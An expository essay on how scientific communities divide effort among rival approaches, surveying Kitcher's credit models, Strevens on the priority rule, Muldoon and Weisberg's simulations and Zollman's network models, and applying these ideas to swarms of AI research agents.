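# The division of cognitive labor in science and in populations of AI research agents

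## How scientists divide up problems, and what a research swarm is

The division of cognitive labor is how members of a research community divide themselves among different approaches to its problems. Some chemists studying a molecule's structure may photograph its crystals with X-rays while others build models of it from rods and balls, and usually nobody has planned the split. Philosophers and social scientists have asked which split would serve a community best and what could lead its members to it. The same questions now arise for large populations of AI systems that do research, including whether they would keep pursuing a variety of approaches and catch their own mistakes.

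An approach is a method, theory or research program that a scientist can choose to pursue, such as X-ray crystallography in the example above. How narrowly to define an approach is partly a matter of choice. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, defines it very narrowly, by its research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory, so two psychologists who study pretend play in children of different ages are following different approaches. If everyone in a community adjusts the details of one theory, the community will look varied under this definition but uniform under a broader one.

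### The puzzle

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated the central difficulty with a fable about chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favored the phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Suppose that at noon on April 23, 1787, one of Lavoisier's experiments moved the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist judges the evidence perfectly and works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to the new chemistry as soon as they hear the news. No chemist has made a mistake, but at every moment the whole profession is working on a theory with about an even chance of being false.

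In Kitcher's second story, chemists want the structure of a "very important molecule", and everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography gives a chemist a better chance of finding it than guesswork with tinker-toy models. They all use X-rays, but only the models would have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem". When everyone picks the most promising approach, the community fails whenever that approach is wrong, because no one is working on the second best.

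The puzzle arises even when the evidence clearly favors one theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move the continents, and it may have been unreasonable to keep believing in continental drift. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks the community was better off for their stubbornness, even if they were irrational.

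Kitcher argues that letting every scientist believe the better theory while some work on the other only moves the difficulty from what scientists believe to what they work on. A scientist who wants true beliefs for herself should also work on the theory most likely to be true, since working on a false one will probably lead to more false beliefs. Working on the weaker theory starts to make sense only once she considers what everyone else is doing.

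The best distribution of scientists across methods can be uneven. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) contrasts the views of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Kuhn thought that a mature science progresses because its members share a single paradigm (a framework of theory, standards and model solutions), while Lakatos wanted rival research programs to compete at all times. Kitcher's position is between theirs. If there are few scientists, or one method is far better than the other, everyone should use the better method; otherwise some should use the other one.

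### Where variety comes from

Kuhn was more open to variety than that contrast suggests. He raised the puzzle before Kitcher did, and he thought ordinary disagreement did much to solve it. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn names five qualities that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists share this list but still reach different verdicts, because each quality is vague and the five often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the day, which needed a stationary earth to explain why stones fall. An astronomer who cared most about accuracy and consistency therefore had good reason not to adopt it. Kepler and Galileo were impressed by a particular kind of simplicity,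 since Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to describe the planets' rough motions and Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn argues that the gains in accuracy would never have come if nobody had found a reason like this to choose the theory.

In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that differences in how individual scientists apply the same values may be "the community's way of distributing risk". Most anomalies turn out to have ordinary explanations, and most new theories are wrong, so science would stop if every scientist treated each anomaly as a crisis. But if no one ever did, there would be few or no revolutions.

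Kitcher assumes, for simplicity, that all scientists interpret the evidence the same way. According to Viola, the philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that real scientists often disagree about which method will work, and that this alone might keep them spread across different methods. The objection seems right for scientists who disagree, so the puzzle is most serious in communities whose members think alike. Kitcher suggests that rivalry can spread scientists out in those communities, because a scientist who wants a prize has a reason to leave a crowded approach for a less crowded one. He and Michael Strevens worked out this idea in mathematical models.

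A research community usually needs a variety of approaches only until it has tested them. Variety that lasts that long and then ends is called transient diversity. For example, du Toit and a few others kept up work on continental drift until evidence from the sea floor persuaded most geologists in the 1960s. In premature convergence, a community settles on one approach before anyone has properly tested the others. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives the example of peptic ulcers. Early results led much of the field to settle on one view, and research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped, though the hypothesis later proved correct for many ulcers.

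### Credit and scrutiny

Credit is the recognition a scientist gets for a discovery, such as Robert Boyle's name on Boyle's law, together with the jobs, prizes and funds that follow from it. Under the priority rule, credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, with little or nothing for later finders, which is why Newton and Leibniz quarreled over who first invented the calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, thought such quarrels normal, because scientific findings belong to the community and recognition is the only property a discoverer keeps in them. Since recognition depends on publication, the desire for it also pushes scientists to share their results. Published claims are then subject to what Merton called organized skepticism, the norm that scientists suspend judgment and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria. He believed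 that fraud was very rare in science and attributed this to the scrutiny of fellow experts, as he saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists were unusually honest.

Merton inferred these norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant. He did not count how often scientists checked results, which matters for error correction, meaning finding and removing false results after someone has produced them. Scientists have several ways to do this. In peer review, specialists judge a colleague's work before publication, as when a journal editor sends a report of a drug trial to two outside physicians. In a reproduction, someone obtains a published result again from the same data, for example by rerunning an economist's code on the original files. In a replication, someone runs a new study to see whether the finding holds, as when a second laboratory repeats a psychology experiment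 with new volunteers.

Practice falls well short of the ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* cites work by John Ioannidis and collaborators showing that scientists seldom attempt replications and that contradicted results persist in the literature. Reviewers also disagree about the same paper, though this may be less of a defect than it looks. The philosopher Carole Lee interprets the disagreement in Kuhn's terms, as reviewers giving different weights to values they share.

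### Why spreading out and checking are separate jobs

Twenty laboratories that each pursue a different theory of a disease, without reading each other's papers, spread their effort well but leave every false result in print. If all twenty worked on one theory and repeated each other's experiments every month, they would catch careless mistakes and occasional fraud. But if they all diagnosed the disease with the same faulty test, their results would agree and the error would remain. Something similar happened with continental drift. A geophysicist who repeated the calculations against it could have found no mistakes in them, because the error was in the shared assumption that continents would have to plow through a rigid sea floor.

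Exploring new approaches and checking existing results also compete for the same people. A scientist who spends a month repeating a colleague's experiment can't spend that month on a new approach, and a maverick who works alone has few fellow experts who can check her work.

The jobs share the problem of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several researchers tend to make on the same items, so that they cannot catch each other's. The laboratories with the faulty test make errors of this kind. Suppose that each of three reviewers overlooks one flaw in ten. If their oversights are independent, all three will miss a given flaw about once in a thousand times. If they always overlook the same flaws, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and one flaw in ten gets through. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that human science is exposed to this problem too,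 because as scientists come to share data, methods and collaborators, they trust each other's work more while their joint certainty becomes less reliable.

### Research agents and swarms

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, the output goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command. A research agent uses this loop to carry out the steps of research. For example, to make a small image classifier more accurate, it might search the literature, propose a change, code and run an experiment, check the accuracy, refine or drop the idea, and write a report.

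A research swarm is many research agents working at the same time on one problem or field. The agents may post to a shared message board or never communicate. A human or machine coordinator may hand out the tasks, or each agent may choose its own. People who build swarms already treat conformity as a risk. For example, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes an environment called the Station, where one prompt is about whether an agent is merely following the leaderboard or the other agents.

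*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* argues that AI agents benefit from working in groups at least as much as human researchers do, and at lower cost. It draws on decades of research about human groups and abstract models of them. How well that research applies to AI agents depends on some differences between agents and scientists, and it is not obvious in advance whether any given difference strengthens or weakens the paper's argument.

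All the agents in a swarm may be copies of one model. The copies do not act identically, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and each agent can have its own instructions and history. But they lack the separate lives and educations that gave Kuhn's scientists their differences of judgment. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) notes that individual people's errors tend to be random, so pooling their predictions can sometimes cancel the errors out, while past work suggests that language models give more uniform answers than human populations do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. It says that AI systems can combine ideas from distant fields and keep alternatives that people would discard too early, but that a system trained on the scientific literature may repeat its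 consensus even where the consensus is wrong, so designers have to build in variety deliberately. Experimenters can measure how widely copies of a model spread across approaches and how often one copy catches another's error.

Agents also have no jobs or prizes to win, so they have no evident reason to leave a crowded approach unless the operator supplies a substitute incentive, such as a score. A public score might worsen the crowding if agents copy the top-scoring work. But agents also have no reputation to lose by repeating someone else's experiment or reporting a failure, work that earns human scientists little credit. It is unclear whether agents do more of this work than human scientists without being instructed to.

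Kitcher explained the idea of a best distribution by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who commands the whole scientific workforce and sees the merits of every theory without error. The operator of a swarm has that command, and can assign a tenth of the agents to the second-best approach without asking anyone to risk a career on it. But the operator lacks the monarch's unerring judgment, so someone still has to work out which neglected approaches deserve that tenth. It's also untested whether an agent ordered to pursue an unpromising idea stays with it or drifts back to the favorite.

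Finally, agents can read each other's results immediately, while scientists wait for papers and conferences. This should prevent much duplicated work, but it may also spread an early mistake to everyone before anyone has tried the alternative. Weisberg describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which better-connected communities agreed sooner but reached the truth less often.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

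A mathematical model or simulation can establish that an outcome follows from certain assumptions. For instance, it can show that prize-seekers spread out across methods when they know each method's chances of success, but not that real scientists know those chances. Field studies of real scientists can find that stiffer competition for credit is associated with a change in what people work on or how carefully they work, though other things have often changed at the same time. Replication projects measure how many findings in a sample hold up, and experiments on peer review measure how many planted errors the reviewers find.

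Experimenters can run the same community of agents again with communication switched off, or with a different model behind half of its members, which nobody can do with a human discipline. But these experiments tend to use short tasks with quick scores, and their models soon go out of date. Reports from swarms at work cover longer and more realistic research, but they often come from the people who built the swarm, and without a second run for comparison it is hard to tell which feature of the swarm produced the result.

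## Mathematical models of credit and the choice of approach

Kitcher thought that a chemist who wants a prize might leave a crowded method for a neglected one. To see when that would happen and whether it would help, he compared the division of labor that gives a community its best chance of success with the one that selfish scientists in the same community would reach on their own.

### Kitcher's model

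Each approach has a success function p(n), the probability that it delivers the answer if n scientists work on it. Kitcher assumes that p(n) is zero when nobody works on the approach, rises with each added scientist, and levels off at a ceiling P, which represents the approach's intrinsic promise. He concedes that extra workers sometimes do harm, as when too many observers disturb the animals they are studying.

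Suppose N scientists choose between two methods, with n on the first and N − n on the second. The community's chance of success is p₁(n) + p₂(N − n), minus the probability that both methods succeed. Kitcher assumes this last probability is zero to simplify the algebra, and reports similar conclusions without the assumption.

His simplest success function is p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of scientists using a method, P is the method's maximum chance of success, and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. With N scientists and two methods, the community does best with n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂)/(2k) scientists on the more promising one. Some scientists should work on the other method whenever ln P₁ − ln P₂ is less than kN, so dividing the labor helps if there are many scientists, if the methods respond quickly, or if the two are about equally promising. For example,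 with 100 chemists, maximum chances of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.1, the best split is 53 to 47. This gives a 0.89 chance of success, compared with 0.60 if everyone uses the better method.

Scientists who only want to use the method that works can easily fail to reach this split. Once most of them use the better method, it is also the one most likely to succeed, so none of them has a reason to switch.

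Scientists who seek credit behave differently. Kitcher supposes that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If a method with n scientists succeeds with probability p(n), each of them has a p(n)/n chance of winning. A scientist on the first method gains by switching if p₂(m + 1)/(m + 1) is greater than p₁(n)/n, where n and m are the numbers already on the first and second methods. A distribution is stable when nobody gains by switching. Kitcher's model owed a lot to the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of sex ratios, in which the rarer sex has more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren until the ratio evens out.

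If the 100 chemists above seek credit, 68 settle on the better method and 32 on the other. That is too many on the better method, but it lowers the community's chance of success by less than one percentage point, because both success functions are nearly flat at those numbers.

Kitcher extends the argument to rival theories, where working on a false theory can do harm. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, u₁ the value of having everyone work on the true theory, −u₁ the value of having everyone work on the false one, and u₂ the smaller value of settling the dispute after a period of divided work. If p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it, dividing the labor is better whenever pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁. In his phlogiston example, q₁ is 0.51 and q₂ is 0.49, so if p is one half, dividing the labor is better as long as u₂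 is more than 4% of u₁. This result relies on his optimistic assumption that a false theory never overcomes all its problems.

### A worked example with ten scientists

Suppose ten scientists choose between approach A, with p(n) = 0.9n/(n + 2), and approach B, with p(m) = 0.5m/(m + 2). The two succeed or fail independently. (They can't exclude each other here, since the ceilings add up to more than 1.)

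| On A | On B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance of at least one success | Expected credit, each on A | Expected credit, each on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.075 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.167 | 0.780 | 0.082 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.720 | 0.250 | 0.790 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.675 | 0.333 | 0.783 | 0.113 | 0.083 |

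If all ten scientists choose A, the community succeeds with probability 0.75 and each scientist expects 0.075 of a prize. The first to switch to B would expect 0.167, so someone switches. Switching then raises the second scientist's expected share from 0.082 to 0.125, and the third's from 0.090 to 0.100. A fourth would drop from 0.100 to 0.083, and any of the three who returned to A would drop from 0.100 to 0.090. So the scientists settle at seven on A and three on B, which gives the community a 0.79 chance of success. A split of eight and two does equally well, and no split does better.

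The selfish split is also one of the best, but this is partly luck. The seventh scientist on A expects 0.1 of a prize but raises A's chance of success by only 0.025. The rest of her expected credit is taken from her six colleagues. Credit-seekers respond to the average return on an approach, while the community cares about what one more person adds. The two can differ, though here the loss would be small, since any split from 9–1 to 6–4 gives at least 0.78.

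Now suppose that B has no chance of success with fewer than three workers, perhaps because it needs an instrument that three people must run. A scientist who moved from A to B by herself would go from 0.075 to zero, so all ten can stay on A indefinitely. A split of seven on A and three on B is still stable and better for everyone, and three scientists who moved together would each go from 0.075 to 0.1.

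Kitcher found the same trap with a smoother function, in which an approach gains slowly from its first few workers, then quickly, then slowly again. An approach needs kN workers to reach its ceiling, where N is the size of the community. With ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and k = 0.2, a lone deserter from the better method gains slightly in a community of 33 and loses slightly in a community of 34. Kitcher concludes that self-interest can fail in communities that are too big, but this result depends on his assumption that the number of workers needed grows with the community. If seven were always enough, growth would make desertion more attractive, because more people on the better method would be sharing the prize.

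His remedy is the laboratory, where a director can move a whole group at once and so supply the critical mass that no single graduate student could. Some "local autocracy" may therefore make science more flexible. The operator of a swarm of research agents might simply assign them to approaches.

Economists have noticed the same exception. *The simple economics of research portfolios* argues that society should generally run several projects on any problem worth pursuing, but only one if increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification. It adds that when scientists of similar ability choose projects with highly correlated risks, we should expect several of them to succeed at once. The ten-scientist example excludes such correlation by making A and B independent. If B could only work when A did, the three people on B would add nothing.

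The example also awards too much credit. The seven people on one approach and the three on the other each expect 0.1 of a prize, which adds up to one whole prize, but the community succeeds only 79% of the time. The extra 0.21 arises because both approaches succeed in 21% of cases, and the example then gives each group a full prize, whereas the priority rule would reward only one.

### Strevens on the priority rule

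In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) tries to explain why scientists who come second to a discovery get so little reward, however close they came. He treats every reward scheme as a way to allocate resources among research programs, and asks which scheme benefits society most.

One alternative to the priority rule is a scheme Strevens calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's probability of success (as described in Muldoon and Weisberg 2011, *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*). He assumes that under the priority rule, the winning program receives a fixed amount of prestige, which its workers divide according to their contributions (quoted in Rubin and Schneider 2021, *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*).

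Strevens argues that the priority rule sends more scientists to the stronger program than Marge does. In the ten-scientist example, Marge leads six scientists to work on A and four on B. If every success earns a full prize, they settle at seven and three, as above. If there is instead only one prize, a coin toss decides who was first when both approaches succeed. With seven scientists on A and three on B, A succeeds 70% of the time and B 30%, so those on B face a coin toss in 70% of their successes and those on A in only 30% of theirs. Someone on B therefore gains by moving to A, and the community settles at eight and two.

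The best division depends on how much a second success is worth. If two successes are worth twice as much as one, the community should maximize the expected number of successes, so six and four is best, with 1.008 expected successes against 0.97 for eight and two. If a second success is worth nothing, the community should maximize the chance of at least one, and eight and two is slightly better. Strevens's case for the priority rule assumes the second situation, which he considers characteristic of science. That assumption seems right for the structure of a molecule, since nobody needs to discover it twice. It's less convincing for vaccines, where a second one may suit patients who can't take the first. A second discovery also helps to confirm the first, and the priority rule does little to reward such checking.

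The rule can also keep too many scientists on one approach. Suppose that whenever both approaches succeed, A gets there first. The first scientist to leave for B would then win only if B succeeded and A failed, a chance of 0.044, and she already expects 0.075 from working on A. All ten scientists therefore stay on A, although her move would have raised the community's chance of success by three percentage points. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) sets out the hopeful case, in which scientists explore fruitful new ideas and stop crowding into fashionable ones, and then investigates how the rule might fail to realize its potential.

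### What scientists would need to know

The scientists in these models know how many colleagues are working on each approach and what its success function is. Muldoon and Weisberg doubted that real scientists know either, so they built simulations that let them remove this knowledge.

In the simulations, 500 scientists are scattered over a surface where distance represents difficulty of communication. Each scientist sees what colleagues within a certain radius are doing, works out what she would add to each of two projects, and picks the one with the higher expected reward under Marge. The projects have the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needs more people to reach it. When every scientist could see all the others, the results matched Strevens's. Everyone in small communities chose the easier project, and as the community grew, more scientists chose the harder one until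 they were the majority.

Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced the radius within which each scientist could see colleagues. At a radius of 12 units or less, most of the 500 scientists chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. Given the geometry of the surface, a scientist sees about 185 colleagues on average at a radius of 12 and about 60 at a radius of 7. A scientist who sees so few people thinks the easier project still needs workers when it already has enough.

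This is a serious problem for the models, but the most extreme result comes from the strong assumption that scientists act as if colleagues they can't see don't exist. A real scientist who knew sixty people in her field would assume there were others. Muldoon and Weisberg consider letting each scientist treat the people she sees as a sample, but object that the sample would be biased, because people mostly talk to colleagues with similar interests, and that she would still need to know the size of the whole field. Her estimate would therefore be rough, but even a poor guess at the size of the field should do better than assuming it includes only the people she knows.

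The second set of simulations let all scientists see what the others were working on, but had them disagree about how easy the projects were. Their beliefs were right on average. With the smallest disagreement, 1% of scientists ended up on the wrong project. With the largest, 7% did, even though about one scientist in six believed that adding people to the harder project would lower its chance of success. The simulated communities therefore coped fairly well with disagreement about the projects, and much less well with ignorance of what other people were doing. Errors were larger in two variations. Making the easier project even easier raised the largest error to nearly 12%, and in a community of only fifty, even the smallest disagreement put about 17% on the wrong project, this time the harder one.

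Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to worsen the division of labor, because it gives scientists another reason to choose the project they already favor too much. They think it could leave nobody working on the less promising project. They agree that the rule works well under Strevens's assumptions, and that those assumptions may hold in small, close-knit fields like the one in which scientists discovered the structure of DNA.

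They also question what a success function could mean. A project that starts from false assumptions will fail however many people join it, so the objective chance that phlogiston chemists would discover the principles of chemical reactivity was zero. If the probabilities instead represent the bets scientists are willing to make, there is no obvious reason for everyone to bet the same way, especially on something new.

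Kitcher anticipated part of this objection. He replied that philosophers already idealize when they assign exact probabilities to theories, and that scientists do have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, or hopeless without more people. Muldoon and Weisberg answer that a rough sense is compatible with quite different success functions. How much this matters depends on how far small mistakes lower the community's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg don't report this; they count the scientists who end up on the wrong approach. In the ten-scientist example, sending one person too many to either approach barely lowers the community's chance. But if B needs three workers, losing one of them eliminates B's entire contribution to that chance.

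### Who gets the credit

In Strevens's model, whoever is first gets the prestige. Rubin and Schneider point out that no central body hands out prestige in real science. Individual scientists hear of a discovery and credit someone with it, and if enough of them credit the same person, that person becomes known as the discoverer. For instance, in 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few people noticed. John Bell found the flaw independently in 1964, when physicists were more ready to hear about it, and he got the credit.

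Rubin and Schneider modeled how credit is assigned when two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. They used networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers prefer to form links with people who already have many. The other scientists learn of the discovery one by one, and each credits the discoverer whose work she hears about first. A discoverer wins the prestige if at least two thirds of the community credits her. Older and better-connected scientists won more often, although they were no better at research. When a second social group entered the field later than the first, members of the older group won about 42% of contests between the groups and lost about 17%, with the rest tied. If the later group was a small minority and people preferred to link with members of their own group, the later group's disadvantage could last indefinitely.

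They then let scientists choose between two research programs partly by how often members of their own group had recently received credit in each. The community started from the best possible division, 70 on one program and 30 on the other, and quickly moved away from it. The printed formula for expected credit counts more than once the case in which both programs succeed, so the direction of this drift is more trustworthy than its size. The drift would also do little harm to the community's chance of success. With their success functions, moving twenty people from the best division to the wrong program lowers that chance from 92.2% to 91.7%. The unfairness in who gets the credit is the more important result.

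### Where approaches and prizes come from

In Kitcher's model, the size of the prize is fixed. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that it depends on how many scientists care about the problem. They compare a school of thought to a computer operating system. Joining a school takes an investment in its techniques and community, and the school becomes more useful as more people join. Members still compete with each other for the school's prizes, but they all gain when it grows, because its prizes then bring more recognition and funding. This gives scientists a reason to join the same school, and De Langhe and Greiff conclude that Kitcher's result no longer holds when scientists can choose among several schools.

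*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor (2014)* adds that someone has to invent the approaches in the first place, using labor that could have gone to existing ones. In its model, the value of contributing to a theory is (A + 1)^α/(P + 1), where A is the number of current adopters, P is the number of contributions so far, and α measures how much scientists gain from working on the same theory. A new theory always has a value of 1. If α is 2, a theory with nine adopters and 49 past contributions has a value of 2, so it attracts more people than a new one would. If it still has nine adopters after 199 contributions, its value is 0.5, and starting a new theory is more attractive. Communities in the model therefore repeatedly gather around a theory and later leave it. But no theory in the model is truer than any other, so the model can explain this turnover without showing that it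 leads to better theories.

### Credit and the love of truth

Kitcher showed that selfish scientists can sometimes do better than pure truth-seekers, but this doesn't mean a community should want only selfish ones. In *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, Zollman (2018) used an economic model to compare scientists who care only about truth, only about credit, or about both. In many situations, but not all, those who cared about both served science best. When he presented the work at UC Irvine in 2016, he assessed two claims for credit, that it makes scientists work harder and that it distributes them well across rival programs, and reached mixed conclusions.

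The philosopher David Hull went further than Kitcher, arguing that science is organized so that selfish motives tend to have the same effects as unselfish ones. Scientists build on each other's findings to win credit, so they have a selfish reason to care whether those findings are reliable. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, object that Hull and his allies looked at science only when it was going well. The same rewards have coincided with many findings that other scientists could not replicate.

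They describe three scientists to show when seeking truth and seeking credit lead to different behavior. One chooses her methods and reports her results without regard to credit. Another cares about truth but also about her career, so she uses whatever methods are standard in her field. A third cares only about credit. When a field has good methods and strict checks, the first two produce work of similar quality. When standards are weak and jobs are scarce, the second becomes less reliable and the third may commit fraud if it brings credit.

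A defender of credit could answer that this calls for better rules rather than better people. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard reply that people who care only about credit can't be relied on to make and maintain those rules. They conclude that science needs a significant proportion of scientists who care about truth. The argument is persuasive about checking, where good work often earns no credit. It's less persuasive about the choice of approach, because a community made up entirely of their first kind of scientist, who ignores credit when choosing a method, could all end up using the same method, like Kitcher's chemists with X-rays. Their conclusion avoids this problem because it leaves room for other kinds of scientists.

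Desmond objects that credit-seeking can't explain why scientists trust each other's assertions by default. He concludes that science policy should not focus only on reforming incentives. Kitcher himself thought that perseverance and loyalty, as well as credit, might keep people on neglected approaches.

### Whether the rule exists for this purpose

Even if the priority rule spreads scientists well across projects, that may not be why science has it. Merton's view that recognition is a discoverer's only property also explains why the runner-up gets nothing and why priority disputes are so angry. Rubin and Schneider note that such disputes can't arise in Strevens's model, where prestige automatically goes to the winner.

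Showing that the priority rule exists because it allocates labor well would require evidence that scientists adopted or kept it for that reason. According to Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, the philosopher Brad Wray thinks that scientists deliberately designed many of their institutions to promote knowledge, even if most people working in them want credit. The priority rule may have been designed this way too, but a model of its benefits can't establish whether it was. Kitcher thought it would be very surprising if institutions that grew up for other purposes turned out to be the best available. Muldoon and Weisberg agree, and add that the present incentives date from a time when scientific communities were closer to the models' assumptions.

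The models show that competition for credit can divide scientists among rival approaches without a planner, sometimes almost as well as a planner could. For this to work, scientists must know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed and which approaches their colleagues are working on, a lone newcomer must be able to make some progress on a neglected approach, and credit must go to the people who earn it. Observation is needed to determine whether a particular field meets these conditions and how much its scientists actually lose when someone else publishes first.

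## Simulations of communities searching for answers

In the credit models, scientists know how promising each approach is and only have to decide where to work. Real scientists find out how good an approach is by trying it or by reading the results of colleagues who did. If a good approach has disappointing first results through bad luck, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would show they were wrong. Philosophers study this risk by programming simulated scientists to follow simple rules, running the simulation thousands of times, and counting how often the community ends up with the right answer.

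### How a community can drop the better option

One of the earliest and most influential of these simulations is by Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, who adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between an old treatment, which everyone knows cures half of all patients, and a new one. The new treatment actually cures 50.1%, but the scientists only know that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is the better one. Every round then has four steps:

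1. Each scientist picks the treatment she thinks is better, which is the new one if her belief is above 0.5.
2. She gives it to a batch of 1,000 patients and counts the cures.
3. She tells her neighbors in a communication network what she found, and they tell her what they found.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule. This multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by a ratio: how probable the results are if it is better, divided by how probable they are if it is worse.

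The old treatment's cure rate is already known, so using it provides no evidence about the new one. If every scientist's belief falls below 0.5, they all use the old treatment and get no further evidence, so the community stays wrong forever.

One batch is weak evidence about a difference this small. The new treatment cures 501 out of 1,000 patients on average, but chance typically moves the count up or down by about 16, so 46% of batches have fewer than 500 cures. A scientist who starts with a belief of 0.51 and sees 480 cures lowers that belief to 0.47 and goes back to the old treatment.

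Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better. Only C and D try it. Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D each get a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. There is a 16% chance that both get such a result. If all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If D had heard only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have continued.

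The outcome can differ if the four form a ring in the order A, C, B, D, so that C and D are not neighbors. After the same two results, C gives up with a belief of 0.41, but D continues. If D only ever hears her own results, she has a one-in-three chance of never giving up, whereas the group had no chance of recovery when everyone heard everything. Three encouraging results in a row from D would also raise her neighbor B's belief from 0.30 to 0.59, and B would start using the new treatment too.

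Zollman compared three kinds of network with up to about ten scientists, running each 10,000 times. In a ring, each scientist hears from two neighbors. A wheel is a ring plus one scientist in the middle who communicates with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The ring found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six scientists and found that the proportion of possible links that existed predicted reliability better than any other common measure. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have cut the group in two. After disappointing results, about four times as many scientists changed treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

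These figures come from runs in which the new treatment was better. When the old one is better, every community eventually settles on it, and a sparse network only makes this take longer. Limiting communication therefore makes a community less likely to miss a good new idea, but it slows the community down whether or not the idea is good.

In this solution to Kitcher's puzzle, each scientist works on the treatment she believes in, and the community stays divided because its members have heard different evidence. The solution doesn't require scientists to seek credit.

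Stubbornness can have the same effect. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let scientists hold their beliefs with different strengths, as if each remembered a certain number of earlier patients. Someone who remembers four successes and four failures, and then sees eight successes in twelve trials, raises her estimate of the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6. Someone who remembers forty of each raises it only to 0.52. When Zollman made the scientists very stubborn, the ranking of the networks reversed. The complete network became the most reliable because it took a lot of shared evidence to change anyone's mind, while many sparse communities still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Sparse communication and stubbornness can therefore substitute for each other, but a community with too much of both may not reach agreement. Zollman concluded that diversity should be transient.

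Zollman's historical example was the long neglect of the bacterial hypothesis about peptic ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the responsible species poorly. Zollman blames the neglect on the study's influence and thinks it would have done less damage if fewer people had read it. Historical work has since challenged this account because nobody had properly shown that the hypothesis was popular before Palmer published. The same critics doubt that other clear cases of harm from too much communication are easy to find. The model therefore describes a possible effect that has no well-established historical example.

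### How often sharing results does harm

Zollman thought the ranking of the three networks would stay the same whatever numbers went into his model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his model with a much wider range of numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting, and found that the ring's advantage usually vanished. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable if the new treatment cured 51% of patients, and had no advantage if it cured 52.5% or more. The advantage disappears because misleading batches become rare as the cure rate rises. A quarter of batches have fewer than 500 cures at a cure rate of 51%, compared with one in twenty at 52.5%.

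Larger communities also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original cure rates, the complete network was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network took 20, so the ring needed about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point in reliability. Smaller batches, by contrast, increased the ring's advantage. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting where the complete network was more reliable, so Zollman's ranking may hold even where the difference is too small to detect.

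They conclude that limiting communication helps only when few researchers, little data per round, or nearly equal options make learning hard. They also consider it odd to advise scientists to share less data precisely when data are scarce. Scientists could instead keep sharing everything and agree on how much evidence they need before dropping a theory.

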